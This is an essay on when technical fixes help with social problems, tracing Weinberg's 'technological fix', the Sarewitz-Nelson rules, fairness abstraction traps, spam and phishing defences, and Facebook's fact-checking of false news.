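# When turning a social problem into a technical safety problem helps, and when it distorts: deception, belief and AI alignment

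## The idea of the technical fix, from 1966 onwards

A technical fix is a technology that reduces a social problem without first changing people's attitudes or habits. For example, passengers used to fall from the crowded running boards of streetcars, and laws, policing and public education did little to prevent it. Engineers then solved the problem by building cars with closing doors and no outside platform to stand on. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, traces that story to Howard Scott, a self-styled engineer who campaigned between the wars for experts to run society. The American physicist Alvin Weinberg named the idea the "technological fix" in the mid-1960s, and engineers, policymakers and their critics have argued about it ever since.

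The argument is relevant to deception and belief because companies and governments have handed much of that problem to engineers. Some of the results are familiar, such as spam filters and security keys (small devices that prove who is logging in). Others deal with what people say and believe, and discussing them requires some definitions. Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whatever the speaker's intent, though people dispute what counts as misleading. Disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive. Content moderation means a platform's decisions to remove, demote, label or leave up what its users post. Alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its designers or users intend, though some researchers prefer wider definitions that include society's interests.

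### Weinberg's question

Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, a government laboratory that grew out of the wartime atomic bomb project. His essay *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966) began as a speech to University of Chicago alumni. By "social engineering" he meant the laws, schooling and moral appeals that people use to change one another's behaviour. He argued that a social problem exists because many individuals behave badly, and that the usual solution is to persuade each of them to change. Building a reactor takes far fewer decisions. Weinberg thought mobilising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy.

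So he asked how far social problems could "be circumvented by reducing them to technological problems". A fix could succeed by eliminating the problem without changing attitudes or, by a lower standard, by altering the problem enough to make it easier to resolve.

One of Weinberg's examples was the safer car. He credited the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader with observing that improving cars would cut traffic deaths faster, and probably more surely, than teaching people to drive carefully. Another example was the intra-uterine device (IUD), which he called probably the most important new fix. The contraceptive pill requires motivation every day, whereas a woman has to accept an IUD only once. Weinberg thought experience in India already supported his view.

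Safer cars have worked well as a technical fix. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, credits its vehicle standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, about 40,000 of them in 2019 alone. That figure comes from a technical report by Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) and depends on an estimate of how many people would have died in unimproved cars. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety* also shows a fall in recorded deaths, from more than 52,000 in 1970 to about 36,000 in 2019, when far more people were on the roads. But the fix depended partly on people changing their habits, because seat belts protect only those who wear them. Over three decades, the share of Americans who did so rose from 66% to 91%.

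The IUD was less successful. In July 1965 India launched a campaign to fit a million women within a year, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Contraceptive for Indian Women*. Time's *India the Loop Way* reported plans for two million a year by 1967 and five million a year after that. *Achievements of Family Planning Programme*, published by India's statistics ministry (MOSPI), records 910,000 insertions in 1966–67, 669,000 the next year, 479,000 the year after and 355,000 in 1972–73. Some of the early fall may be due to a switch to sterilisations, which more than doubled in 1967–68. Insertions did not pass five million a year until 1990–91.

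However, the number of insertions does not show how many women kept using the device. *Barriers and Acceptance of Intrauterine Contraceptive Devices (IUCD) Among Married Women* cites national surveys that put use at 2.0% in 1992–93 and 1.5% in 2015–16, although government clinics offered the device free. Many women may have had it removed, or clinics may have overcounted insertions; the totals cannot show which. In either case, Weinberg had pictured persuading a woman once, but she can later decide to have the device removed.

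Weinberg also wrote that the availability of "a crisp and beautiful technological solution" helps to focus attention on the problem it solves. He doubted that people would have been so concerned about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been available to end it. He meant this as a point in favour of technology, but it can equally serve as a warning, because people may focus on whichever part of a problem has a technical fix.

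In August 1965, harsh police treatment of a Black motorist set off a week of rioting in Watts, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) reports that two days after the riots ended, Weinberg wrote to one of President Johnson's science advisers. He suggested that the government could air-condition slum dwellings, because riots seemed to come in the hottest weather. He soon had a price of $40 million for some 150,000 homes. His proposal treated the problem as "personal discomfort", which an engineer could do something about, and left out racism and poverty. Weinberg admitted that the approach was superficial and "possibly heartless", and he wanted it only to hold things steady while deeper social changes took effect.

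He made the same concession about fixes in general. They tend to be "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold until something disturbs them, and they often replace one social problem with another. He concluded that technology would never replace social engineering, but would give the social engineer more options and more time.

Critics from the 1970s onwards doubted that anyone would use the time. The philosopher Arne Naess thought that technological fixes favoured current ways of living and the interests behind them, and another philosopher, Alan Drengson, argued that they could camouflage the sources of larger problems. The historian Thomas Hughes concluded from a set of case studies that "most technological fixes leave us in a fix". His conclusion deserves some caution, because historians picked out those cases as technological fixes after the event. People soon stop thinking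 of a fix that works perfectly as the answer to a social problem, as most have with the streetcar door.

### Three rules for telling good candidates from bad

In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar at Arizona State University, and Richard Nelson, an economist at Columbia, tried to work out in advance which problems suit a technical fix. Their article in Nature compared vaccination with teaching children to read. Almost everyone values both, and researchers have studied both at length, but disease prevention has improved greatly and the teaching of reading has not. Sarewitz and Nelson used this contrast to draw up three rules, which Pielke quotes in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*.

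They first require that the technology itself "largely embody" the cause and effect that link the problem to its solution. A vaccine does this because nearly everything that matters for preventing the disease is in the vial. It therefore works reliably even within what they call "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". A reading method, by contrast, depends on the particular teacher and class.

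People must also be able to judge the effect by criteria that few of them dispute. The United States had almost 58,000 cases of polio in 1952, before there was a vaccine, and none in 2000, so the vaccine's effect is hard to deny. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* recounts that Sarewitz and Nelson found no method of teaching reading that had stayed dominant, and no compelling evidence of improvement even over a century. Supporters of phonics, who teach reading through the sounds of letters, would contest that judgement, which shows how much harder it is to agree on the effect of a teaching method than on that of a vaccine.

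Their remaining rule is to expect research to contribute most when it improves a standardised core that already works. Vaccination had such a core more than two centuries ago, thanks to folk wisdom and trial and error, and scientists have been refining it since. Where a problem fails these tests, Sarewitz and Nelson objected to selling research on it as a solution for the short or medium term, but not to the research itself.

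When Sarewitz and Nelson applied their rules to climate change, they preferred research on capturing carbon dioxide from the air to research on low-carbon energy, according to Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes*. A machine that removes the gas acts on the problem directly and lets people continue to disagree about how to live. Sarewitz and Nelson regarded that as a key merit of a successful fix, but it is a defect for anyone who wants to change how people live.

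Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz conclude in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technological progress. Innovation is too uncertain for any set of conditions to guarantee success, and Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery with no body of theory and no standardised core to build on. The battery seems a weak counterexample to advice about social problems, since Volta was not trying to solve one. Still, the three economists sensibly recommend using the rules to exclude unpromising routes, then pursuing several of the rest in parallel.

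The Covid-19 pandemic tested vaccines, the model case of a technical fix. In *The Vaccine Exception* (Issues in Science and Technology, early 2021), Sarewitz called vaccines "an exception, not an exemplar". He contrasted them with masks, whose benefit depends on the material, the fit, the setting and the distance between people, so that evidence about masks gets tangled up with values. Axios' *COVID vaccines show the promise — and limits — of technofixes* (2021) pointed out that even the best vaccine achieves little among millions of people who refuse it. Pielke adds that a vaccine's success can make its benefit harder to see, because people who have never seen polio have to take that benefit on trust. A vaccination programme therefore depends on people believing what doctors tell them, as well as on the cause and effect that the vaccine embodies inside the body.

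This distinction also applies to deception. A security key stops a thief from logging in with a stolen password alone, whatever the owner thinks about security. A warning label on a news story works only through the reader's judgement, and readers disagree about which stories deserve one.

### Proxies and narrowing

Suppose a school wants its pupils to understand what they read. Understanding is slow to assess, so teachers count how many words each child reads aloud correctly in a minute. The count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about. It does no harm by itself, and it may show teachers which children need help.

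Now suppose the school makes a higher count its goal, drills the children in speed, and announces at the end of the year that it has taught them to read. This is narrowing, which means replacing a problem with a smaller, measurable one and then treating success on the smaller one as success on the whole. Narrowing requires both steps. A school that drills speed and claims only that its pupils read faster has chosen a modest, perhaps poor, goal, but it has not misled anybody about what it achieved.

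Proxies also tend to become less reliable once people aim at them, which is known as Goodhart's law. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from American employment law. Under the "four-fifths rule", regulators take it as strong evidence of unlawful discrimination if an employer selects one protected group at less than 80% of the rate of another. An employer who hires 50 of every 100 men who apply and 35 of every 100 women has a ratio of 70%, but would reach the 80% threshold by hiring 40 of every 100 women. Regulators meant the rule as an aid to diagnosis, but some practitioners now enforce it strictly and fail to consider other kinds of discrimination, including any that the remaining applicants may have faced.

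### The abstraction traps, and a reply

Programmers are trained to narrow problems through abstraction, which means treating part of a system as a box with defined inputs and outputs and ignoring what lies outside. Software would be impossible without it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that the same habit goes wrong when the goal is social. "Sociotechnical" here means concerning people, institutions and technology as one system. They criticize research on fair machine learning, which tries to make software that learns from data treat groups of people fairly. They had worked in that field themselves.

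Their running example is the risk score that many American courts use before trial to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear. A developer may promise that, at given thresholds, racial disparity will stay below some percentage. But judges follow the scores only some of the time. If they override the scores more often for one group than for another, the promise may no longer hold for who goes to jail, which is the outcome that matters. Selbst and colleagues call the developer's failure to account for the judge the framing trap.

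There are four more traps. In the portability trap, developers move a tool from one setting to another, such as from hiring to bail, although the assumptions behind it no longer fit. In the formalism trap, they replace a contested idea with a formula. The four-fifths rule illustrates this, because in law its 80% threshold only opens an inquiry. The employer may reply that a test is necessary for the job, and the other side may then show that a less discriminatory test would work. Software that encodes only the threshold leaves out the rest of this legal procedure.

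The ripple effect trap is failing to foresee how people will react. Judges may defer to a number because it looks rigorous, and defendants asked how many of their friends have been arrested have a reason to lie. The last trap, solutionism, is overlooking the possibility that the best answer involves no new technology. A court could, for instance, release people charged with nonviolent offences without scoring them.

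Selbst and colleagues borrow the phrase "closure by redefinition of the problem" to describe how researchers restate a problem as one that their tool can solve, and then declare it solved. This is very close to narrowing.

The paper supports its argument with examples rather than a count of how many fairness tools fail in these ways, so it cannot establish how common the failures are. It also gives little guidance on how large the box should be, beyond suggesting at least one technical and one social element. The authors admit that including everyone affected would cancel the benefits of abstraction. Researchers have still kept using the framework. For example, de Troya and colleagues (2025) build on it when they describe how abstraction strips out nuance as information passes between disciplines.

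Abebe and colleagues accept much of this, including that technology can't solve injustice by itself. They differ on what happens when someone writes a vague aim down as mathematics. A law that requires social workers to act in a child's "best interests" leaves much room for interpretation, which can hide bias. A programmer has to specify a goal, so other people can object to it.

One of their examples concerns subsidies for households that might suddenly lose income. An agency could try to minimise either the number of families that fall into hardship or the chance that the worst-off family does. Both are reasonable readings of "protect families from hardship", yet in some cases they rank the households in exactly the opposite order. Officials who all endorsed that goal could go for years without noticing that they disagreed about the policy.

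Pretrial scores, which also appear in their paper, support the other side of the argument. The legally relevant risk at a bail hearing is that a defendant will flee or hurt someone. But the scores often predict any missed hearing, and people also miss hearings because they lack transport or confuse the date. Because the developers had to define what they were predicting, critics could point out that it differed from the legal risk, and more than a hundred civil rights organisations opposed the tools or raised serious concerns.

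So the same instrument settled the question for some people and opened it up for others. The difference seems to depend less on the mathematics than on who can see and change the definition. Formalising a problem exposes nothing if designers make their choices in private or settle for whatever data is cheapest, which Abebe and colleagues concede may happen.

They call this role of computing the "formalizer" and describe three others. As a diagnostic, computing is used to measure a problem, not to cure it. For example, researchers showed that commercial face-analysis software performed worse on women and on people with darker skin, and Microsoft and IBM reported improvements in response. As a synecdoche, a part that stands for a whole, computing draws attention to an older problem. Readers who would not pick up a book on poverty policy will read one about the algorithms that administer it,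 although they may then blame the algorithms rather than the policy.

The role of "rebuttal" is to show what a technology cannot do, and mathematics can do this conclusively. Suppose a score sorts defendants into a high-risk class, 60% of whom will miss a hearing, and a low-risk class, 10% of whom will. Suppose these percentages hold in two groups of 100 people, but 50 people in one group will miss a hearing and only 20 in the other. Then 80 people in the first group must be classed as high-risk, including 32 of the 50 who would have turned up, or 64%. In the second group, 20 people must be classed as high-risk, including 8 of the 80 who would have turned up, or 10%. Unless prediction is perfect, no algorithm can remove this kind of disparity while the scores keep the same meaning for both groups, so people have to decide which sort of fairness they want.

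Other rebuttals concern only what tools can do at the time, and those go out of date. Abebe and colleagues cite advocates who warned policymakers that it was "technically infeasible" for software to identify fake news, but language software has improved greatly since then. The sociologist Kevin Haggerty had seen the same danger in an earlier campaign against surveillance cameras. Opponents kept pointing out that the cameras did not work, and he wondered whether they would be pleased if the cameras did work.

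## Spam and phishing, 1996 to today: deception treated as filtering and authentication

Spam is unwanted bulk email, most of which tries to sell something. Phishing uses fake messages and websites to trick people into giving away passwords or other secrets. Engineers have treated spam mainly as a filtering problem, in which software separates wanted mail from unwanted. They increasingly treat phishing as an authentication problem, in which a website and a user's device prove to each other who they are. Neither approach depends on people becoming harder to fool, so both count as technical fixes. They are probably the best technical fixes anyone has found for deception.

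### Graham's filter

Early spam filters followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing such rules before he gave up. As he recalls in *A Plan for Spam* (2002), looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, along with 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few per cent of spam were much harder to catch, because stricter rules also produced more false positives, which are legitimate messages mistaken for spam. Graham thought that for most people losing a legitimate message was about ten times as bad as receiving spam.

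Graham turned to statistics instead. Jason Rennie's program ifile was already using statistical filtering to file email and discard junk in 1996, according to Finn Brunton's history *Spam* (2013). But Graham's version worked much better than earlier ones, and his essay made the method popular.

Graham's filter learned from about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones. It split each message into words, including those in the normally hidden headers that record its route, and counted how often each word occurred in each collection. It doubled the counts for legitimate mail, to reduce false positives, and then calculated what share of each word's occurrences came from spam. If a word occurs 194 times in the spam and 3 times in an equally large collection of legitimate mail, doubling turns the 3 into 6, and the word's spam probability is 194 out of 200, or 0.97.

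For each new message, the software picked the fifteen words whose probabilities lay farthest from 0.5 and combined them using a rule that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes. For just two words, with probabilities *a* and *b*, the formula is:

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

With 0.97 and 0.90, the first product is 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.873 and the second is 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.003. Dividing the first by their sum, 0.876, gives about 0.997, and Graham treated anything above 0.9 as spam. Words typical of ordinary mail lower the result. If the same message contains a word with a probability of 0.05, the result falls to 0.94. A second such word lowers it to 0.45, and the message gets through.

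The formula treats words as independent, which they are not. It also starts by assuming that half of all mail is spam. Graham chose this figure because the share of his own mail that was spam (the base rate) changed from hour to hour. The assumption did little harm while spam was plentiful, but the same evidence justifies much less confidence when the thing being searched for is rare. If only one message in a hundred were spam, the two words in the example would justify a probability of about 0.75 rather than 0.997.

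At first, Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 in every 1,000 spam messages, with no false positives among about 4,000 legitimate ones. In *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), he reported that an improved version had missed 4 of about 1,750 spam messages in a month. By then he had found 5 false positives among some 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06%, though he thought the sample too small to trust. He also cited a Bayesian filter from 1998 that caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. At that rate, someone who received 100 legitimate messages a week would lose about one of them.

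Graham had tested the filter only on his own mail, which was unusually easy to tell from spam. He used a programming language called Lisp, and nobody was trying to sell him anything with that word, so it worked almost like a password. He did not consider this cheating, because he wanted each user to have a separate filter trained on their own mail. Users would have two delete buttons, one for spam and one for other mail, and the filter would learn from which one they pressed.

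This arrangement explains much of the method's success. Graham pointed out that "to the recipient, spam is easily recognizable", so the people pressing the button would rarely be wrong. Users also did not have to agree with one another, since each could decide what counted as spam. Outsiders find spam harder to recognize. Brunton describes how two researchers, Cormack and Lynam, tried to label emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron that a federal regulator had made public. They marked many betting pools, stock tips and religious mailings as spam, but later suspected they had been wrong, because they could not tell how sender and recipient knew each other.

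So spam filtering easily meets Sarewitz and Nelson's requirement for a measure of success that few people dispute. The classifiers platforms later built for false news lacked this advantage, because a reader who believes a false story will not report it as false.

### How the filter both won and lost

Graham hoped that filters would make spam unprofitable as well as keep it out of his inbox. He argued that spammers were businessmen who could make money from a response rate of at most 15 per million messages, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue, because sending spam cost them almost nothing. If filters lower the response rate far enough, he argued, "the spammers will actually stop sending it".

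Brunton thinks filtering partly worked. In *An Infinite Continuum of Spewage* (2010), he writes that the filter won by "effectively destroying spam as it then existed". The spammers of the 1990s had pretended to be respectable marketers. Their sales talk, and the legal notices some felt obliged to include, were the kind of regular language that a Bayesian filter learns to catch. New laws and more effective policing also helped drive them out.

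The remaining spammers were mostly criminals, who had no need to sound like salesmen. Some padded their messages with innocent words to skew the filter's calculation. Random dictionary words did not help, because most words are rare, and a filter treats a word it has no data on as roughly neutral. Spammers needed ordinary prose, and they found it in online copies of old novels. Brunton, who calls the result "litspam", traced one 45-word message to four works, including Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Lost World* and Sinclair Lewis's *Main Street*.

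Recipients who deleted litspam without marking it as spam trained the filter to treat it as legitimate, but marking it trained the filter to treat words like "laughed" as signs of spam, which made later false positives more likely.

The economics of spam changed too. When few messages get through, each success has to earn more, so criminals turned to phishing, identity theft and malicious software. Brunton estimated that a successful message could now bring in many thousands of dollars instead of five or ten. Spammers also built botnets, networks of hijacked computers that could send far more messages at very little cost, although Graham had assumed they were already sending as much as they could. In one early test mailbox, 45 of 222 messages, or about 20%, were junk. By the time Brunton was writing, junk's share of the mail reaching the filters had tripled or quadrupled.

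Brunton's account is a history, so it can't separate the effect of filters from that of laws, policing and the growth of online banking. Thieves were already phishing for the passwords of America Online customers in the mid-1990s, so filters did not create the practice. Still, his main point seems right. Filters succeeded at what they were measured on, keeping spam away from readers, but they didn't make criminals stop.

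Graham wrote that he would consider the spam problem solved if he thought he could keep up his filtering rates, but he could not count on this because "spam evolves". He predicted that much of it would consist of a few neutral words followed by a link. He therefore avoided narrowing, which would have meant treating a low miss rate in 2002 as the end of deception by email.

### Following the money

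A filter affects only whether a message is delivered, but a spammer who wants to sell something needs much more than delivery. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues set out to measure the rest of the business and find its weakest point.

One of their purchases involved companies and servers in six countries. In October 2010 a botnet delivered an email advertising Viagra. The email linked to a website whose name was registered with a Russian company. The server that translated the name into an address was in China, and the server that hosted the site was in Brazil. A server in Turkey took the card details, a bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and ten days later a parcel arrived from Chennai in India.

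The researchers gathered nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam. They used software to visit a sample that covered almost all the sites, and picked out those that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods or pirated software. They identified 45 "affiliate programmes" behind these sites, businesses that ran the shops and paid spammers a commission, typically 30–50%, for each sale. The researchers then attempted 120 purchases. The card issuer authorised 76, and 56 went through to settlement. All but seven of those 56 orders arrived.

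Later accounts put the number of banks at either 3 or 13, and both figures come from the paper. Levchenko and colleagues reported that their 76 authorised purchases led to 13 banks, although their list has 14 names. Three of these banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. That share is based on the amount of spam advertising each programme, so it is not strictly a share of sales.

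The banks were a good target because spammers relied on only a few of them and could not easily replace them. A single Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the spammers' domain names, but the spammers could buy new ones elsewhere for under a dollar each. A new bank account for this kind of business took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly offer one. The researchers kept buying for another four months, during which many programmes changed banks but only one new bank appeared. The researchers suggested that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks they had identified.

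In 2011 Visa tightened its rules for banks that served online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeit goods, and brand owners began to use those rules. A company could buy a counterfeit of its own product, see which bank had taken the money and complain. iTnews' *Visa threatens banks over spammer accounts* describes how complaints went through an industry coalition, whose members included Microsoft and Rolex, to Visa, which then pressured the bank. In forum posts translated by Krebs on Security (2012), the manager of one pharmacy programme complained that fines of $25,000 per offending domain had begun "raining down on merchants" in November 2011.

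McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, tested the results. The team, which overlapped with the earlier one, tracked 40 affiliate programmes over two years. Each time a programme's merchant account went out of use, the team recorded what happened to its own next purchase. If a brand owner had complained about the account, the purchase went through a new bank in 33 of 48 cases (69%) and failed in 10 (21%). Without a complaint, it went through a new bank in 84 of 185 cases (45%) and failed in 34 (18%).

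So complaints usually moved sellers to another bank, and the failure rate was only slightly higher than without complaints. But moving was expensive, because banks commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a programme that lost its account could also lose that money, often more than $1 million.

Pirated software was the exception. One manufacturer complained about every programme that sold it, and then about each new account they opened. After complaints, 6 of 16 software purchases failed, compared with 4 of 32 medicine purchases. These numbers are small, but sellers' messages support them. One seller wrote on a Russian-language forum, "The sun is setting on the OEM era" ("OEM" was the trade's name for pirated software). A week later, another post reported that all the programmes had closed.

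The survivors adapted, just as spammers had adapted to Graham's filter. Some pharmacies demanded photographs of identity documents to keep investigators out, which also drove away real customers. Two software programmes kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products, because only a brand's owner could complain about it. Pharmacies began replacing Viagra with its generic equivalent for the same reason. Others disguised what they were selling. Banks label each card payment with a type of business, and nearly 90% of the pharmacy payments carried the right label in 2010, but about 70% carried a false one in the last two months of the study.

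McCoy and colleagues counted bank accounts and failed purchases, so their results do not show how much spam disappeared. But the approach lasted. Google (2015) listed disrupting payments for spam-advertised pharmacies and software among its academic partners' successes. Visa has since replaced its 2011 programme with a broader one that still holds banks responsible for illegal sales.

Whether this counts as a technical fix is debatable. The researchers used computing to find the weak point, a role Abebe and colleagues call diagnostic, but closing the accounts then depended on contracts, fines and persistent lawyers. The campaign did not require persuading customers to stop buying, and nobody asked why they were buying medicines from strangers. Levchenko and colleagues report that spammers often claimed to be meeting a real need in the West and saw the campaign against them as protection for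 Western companies. The spammers' account was self-serving, but closing a bank account in Baku does not help a customer who can't afford a prescription.

### Security keys and phishing training

Phishing is harder to filter than ordinary spam because a good phishing message looks like a note from the recipient's employer or bank, while an advertisement has to be recognizable as one. Recipients who fall for the message won't report it as spam, so the filter loses its most reliable source of labels for messages that are already hard to detect.

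A security key's protection does not depend on what the recipient believes. When someone registers a key with a website, the key creates a pair of linked numbers for that site alone. It keeps one secret and gives the other to the site. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, and the browser passes it to the key with the address of the site the user is actually visiting. The key signs both with its secret number, and the site checks the signature with the other number.

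Suppose a criminal copies a bank's login page perfectly and puts it at a slightly different address. The customer may be completely convinced and type in the password. But the browser sends the false address to the security key, which has no secret number for that address and so can't sign. Even if the criminal persuaded the customer to register the key with the false site, the signature would contain the wrong address and the real bank would reject it. A six-digit code sent by text message doesn't provide this protection, because a customer who types a password into the false page will usually type the code there too.

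Google began to require security keys for its staff in early 2017. The next year it told the security journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had since lost a work account to phishing. This was Google's own claim, and there was no control group, so other protections may also have helped. The result is believable mainly because it follows from how a key works. In Sarewitz and Nelson's terms, the device embodies the link between cause and effect. Passkeys now offer the same protection without a separate device, by storing the secret numbers on a phone or computer.

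Criminals can still bypass a key by talking a help desk into resetting the account, choosing another login method that the site still allows, or infecting the computer and taking over a session after the owner has logged in. None of these attacks depends on the owner failing to spot a false website.

Most large employers also rely on training. Usually they send staff imitation phishing messages and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), a randomised trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health. Each employee received one imitation message in each of eight months during 2023. Those in the control group saw only an error page after clicking. Four other groups saw either a page to read or an interactive exercise, which gave general advice or discussed the message that had just fooled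 them.

On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the effect of the message itself. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of the staff clicked at least once. The mandatory annual security course did no better. People who had just completed it were about as likely to click as those who had taken it many months before.

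At these rates, an employer that sent the vacation message in the first month and the password message in the last would see the click rate fall from about 31% to 2% even if nobody had learned anything. Without a control group, the employer might well credit the training. Clicks are also only a proxy for the harm an employer fears, since someone who clicks may still stop before entering a password, and a thief with the password still can't log in to an account that also requires a key.

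One reason for the small effect is that people hardly looked at the lessons. More than half the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later message than those who received one and did not finish. But careful people may be more likely both to finish a lesson and to avoid a bad link, so requiring everyone to finish might not produce the same reduction. Ho and colleagues think some of the benefit was real, because finishing a page of static advice was not associated with lower odds of clicking, but they leave the question open.

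The trial covers one organisation and one common style of training, so a longer course that people actually attended might do better. It also counted clicks, while Google counted stolen accounts, so the two results can't be compared directly. But the key works even when someone is fooled, whereas training depends on thousands of busy people making the right judgement every time.

### When the victim makes the payment

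Neither filters nor keys can do much about one kind of fraud. A caller claims to be from the fraud department of the victim's bank, says that thieves are emptying the account and tells the victim to move the money to a "safe" one. The victim opens the bank's real website, logs in with a genuine passkey and sends the money. The bank's identity checks all give the correct result, because the customer really is making the payment, but the caller has lied about the reason for it.

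British banks call this authorised push payment fraud. Their trade body, UK Finance, put the losses at about £450 million in 2024, out of £1.17 billion lost to all payment fraud. That year Americans reported losing about $6.6 billion to investment fraud, according to the FBI, and organisations reported losing about $2.8 billion to criminals who posed by email as suppliers or executives. The FBI attributed only $70 million to phishing and similar impersonation, although it received more complaints about that than about any other crime. Many victims report nothing, and the categories overlap because a phishing message often begins a fraud that the FBI records under another name. Even so, the largest sums went to criminals who had won the victim's trust, often over weeks or months.

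Banks' technical defences include checking whether the name on the receiving account matches the one the customer typed, delaying unusual transfers and displaying warnings. But a victim who already believes the criminal's story may ignore a warning, and criminals often tell victims in advance to expect the message and disregard it.

Britain has therefore also changed who bears the loss. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims of these frauds, up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank that received the money pays half. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look more closely at who is opening its accounts, much as Visa's fines did for the banks that served spammers, though it doesn't make anyone harder to deceive.

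## False news on platforms, 2016 to 2019: classifiers, labels and rules on fake accounts

In 2016 Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump. Many people blamed both results on lies that had spread through social media, such as a story that the Pope had endorsed Trump. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at first said that more than 99% of what people saw on the site was authentic (Poynter, 2017). But by December 2016 the company was testing a system to find false stories and slow their spread.

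The system drew heavily on the fight against spam. In *Hard Questions* (2018), the product manager Tessa Lyons wrote that much of the misinformation on Facebook was "financially motivated, much like email spam in the 90s". Spammers invented sensational stories to draw people to their own websites, where they earned money from adverts. Facebook hoped to make this unprofitable, as Graham had hoped to do with junk email. Hardly anyone defends inventing news for advertising money, so this part of the problem suited a technical approach.

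However, false news did not itself break Facebook's rules. The company removed fake accounts and spam, but when a real person shared a false story, Facebook left the story up and tried to show it to fewer people. It also did not want to decide which stories were false. "We cannot become arbiters of truth ourselves," wrote Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, in *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News* (2016). Facebook therefore had outside fact-checkers judge the stories and built software to support their work.

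### The fact-checking pipeline

The process began with flagging posts that might be false. Users could report a post, and software looked for comments expressing disbelief, such as "No way this is real!" (Facebook, *Responding to The Guardian*, 2018). In the United States, Facebook also trained the software on stories that fact-checkers had already rated. Mosseri's team tested whether it could spot misleading headlines by finding articles that people became much less likely to share after reading them.

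Fact-checkers then chose stories from the resulting list, rated their accuracy and wrote articles explaining the ratings. They worked for independent organisations, such as PolitiFact and Snopes, that had signed a shared code of principles. In a second *Hard Questions* post, Lyons (2018) admitted that checking a single claim could take hours or even days. Publishers could dispute a rating or correct their story.

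Once a fact-checker had rated a story false, Facebook showed it lower in News Feed, the main stream of posts each user sees. The company said this cut future views by more than 80% on average. Pages and websites that repeatedly shared false stories lost reach for everything they posted, and could no longer advertise on Facebook or earn money through it.

Software also searched for copies of debunked claims. For example, after a French fact-checker debunked the claim that you can save someone having a stroke by pricking their finger with a needle, Facebook found more than 1,400 links making the same claim, on over 20 web domains, according to Lyons (2018), in *Increasing Our Efforts to Fight False News*. Lyons told a conference that her team had set the software to avoid false positives and was therefore "probably missing some" (Poynter, 2018). Matching was probably the most sensible use of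 software in the system, because a person had already decided that the claim was false and the computer only had to recognise it.

There were always few fact-checkers compared with the size of the task. Facebook had 25 partner organisations in 14 countries in June 2018 and 35 in 24 countries that December, while users posted more than a billion items a day. Facebook conceded in *The Next Phase in Fighting Misinformation* (2019) that there were not enough professional fact-checkers in the world.

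Fact-checks were also slow. In an October 2017 email obtained by BuzzFeed News, a Facebook manager told the company's fact-checking partners that a false rating cut a story's later views by 80%. The manager added that the process commonly took over three days and that most views came before then. If a false story would get 1,000 views, 700 of them before the rating, an 80% cut in the remaining 300 would prevent 240 views, or 24% of the total. The program prevented no views of stories that checkers never saw, and the manager acknowledged that "we miss many".

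Better evidence came much later, in *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (Cagé, Gallo and colleagues, 2025). One of the researchers worked as a fact-checker at the French news agency AFP for 18 months from December 2021 and kept records of 944 hoaxes that its staff considered. The researchers compared the stories AFP checked with similar ones it did not check. Fact-checking reduced the circulation of misinformation on Facebook by about 8%, and the whole effect came from stories that AFP rated "False". It also more than doubled the rate at which users deleted the posts concerned and made those users less likely to share misinformation later.

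The 8% and 80% figures are compatible, because Facebook counted only the views that came after a rating. The 8% figure is more useful because it comes closer to measuring how much fact-checking reduced the spread of misinformation. The estimate depends on the unchecked stories being a fair comparison. Indicator's *An 18 month study found that fact checking on Facebook reduced engagement* reports that AFP dropped some stories because it lacked time and others because it could not find definitive evidence. Only the second reason could bias the comparison. Facebook's parent company, Meta, ended the programme in the United States in January 2025 but has renewed many contracts elsewhere to the end of 2026.

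### Why Facebook dropped the "disputed" flags

At first, Facebook put a red "disputed" flag on any story that two checkers had rated false. It dropped the flags after a year. In *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles*, Lyons (2017) cited academic research suggesting that a strong image such as a red flag "may actually entrench deeply held beliefs". Facebook's designers also complained that readers had to click too many times to learn why a story was disputed and that the company struggled to apply the flags quickly, as MarTech reported in *Facebook will no longer flag fake news link with 'Disputed' label*.

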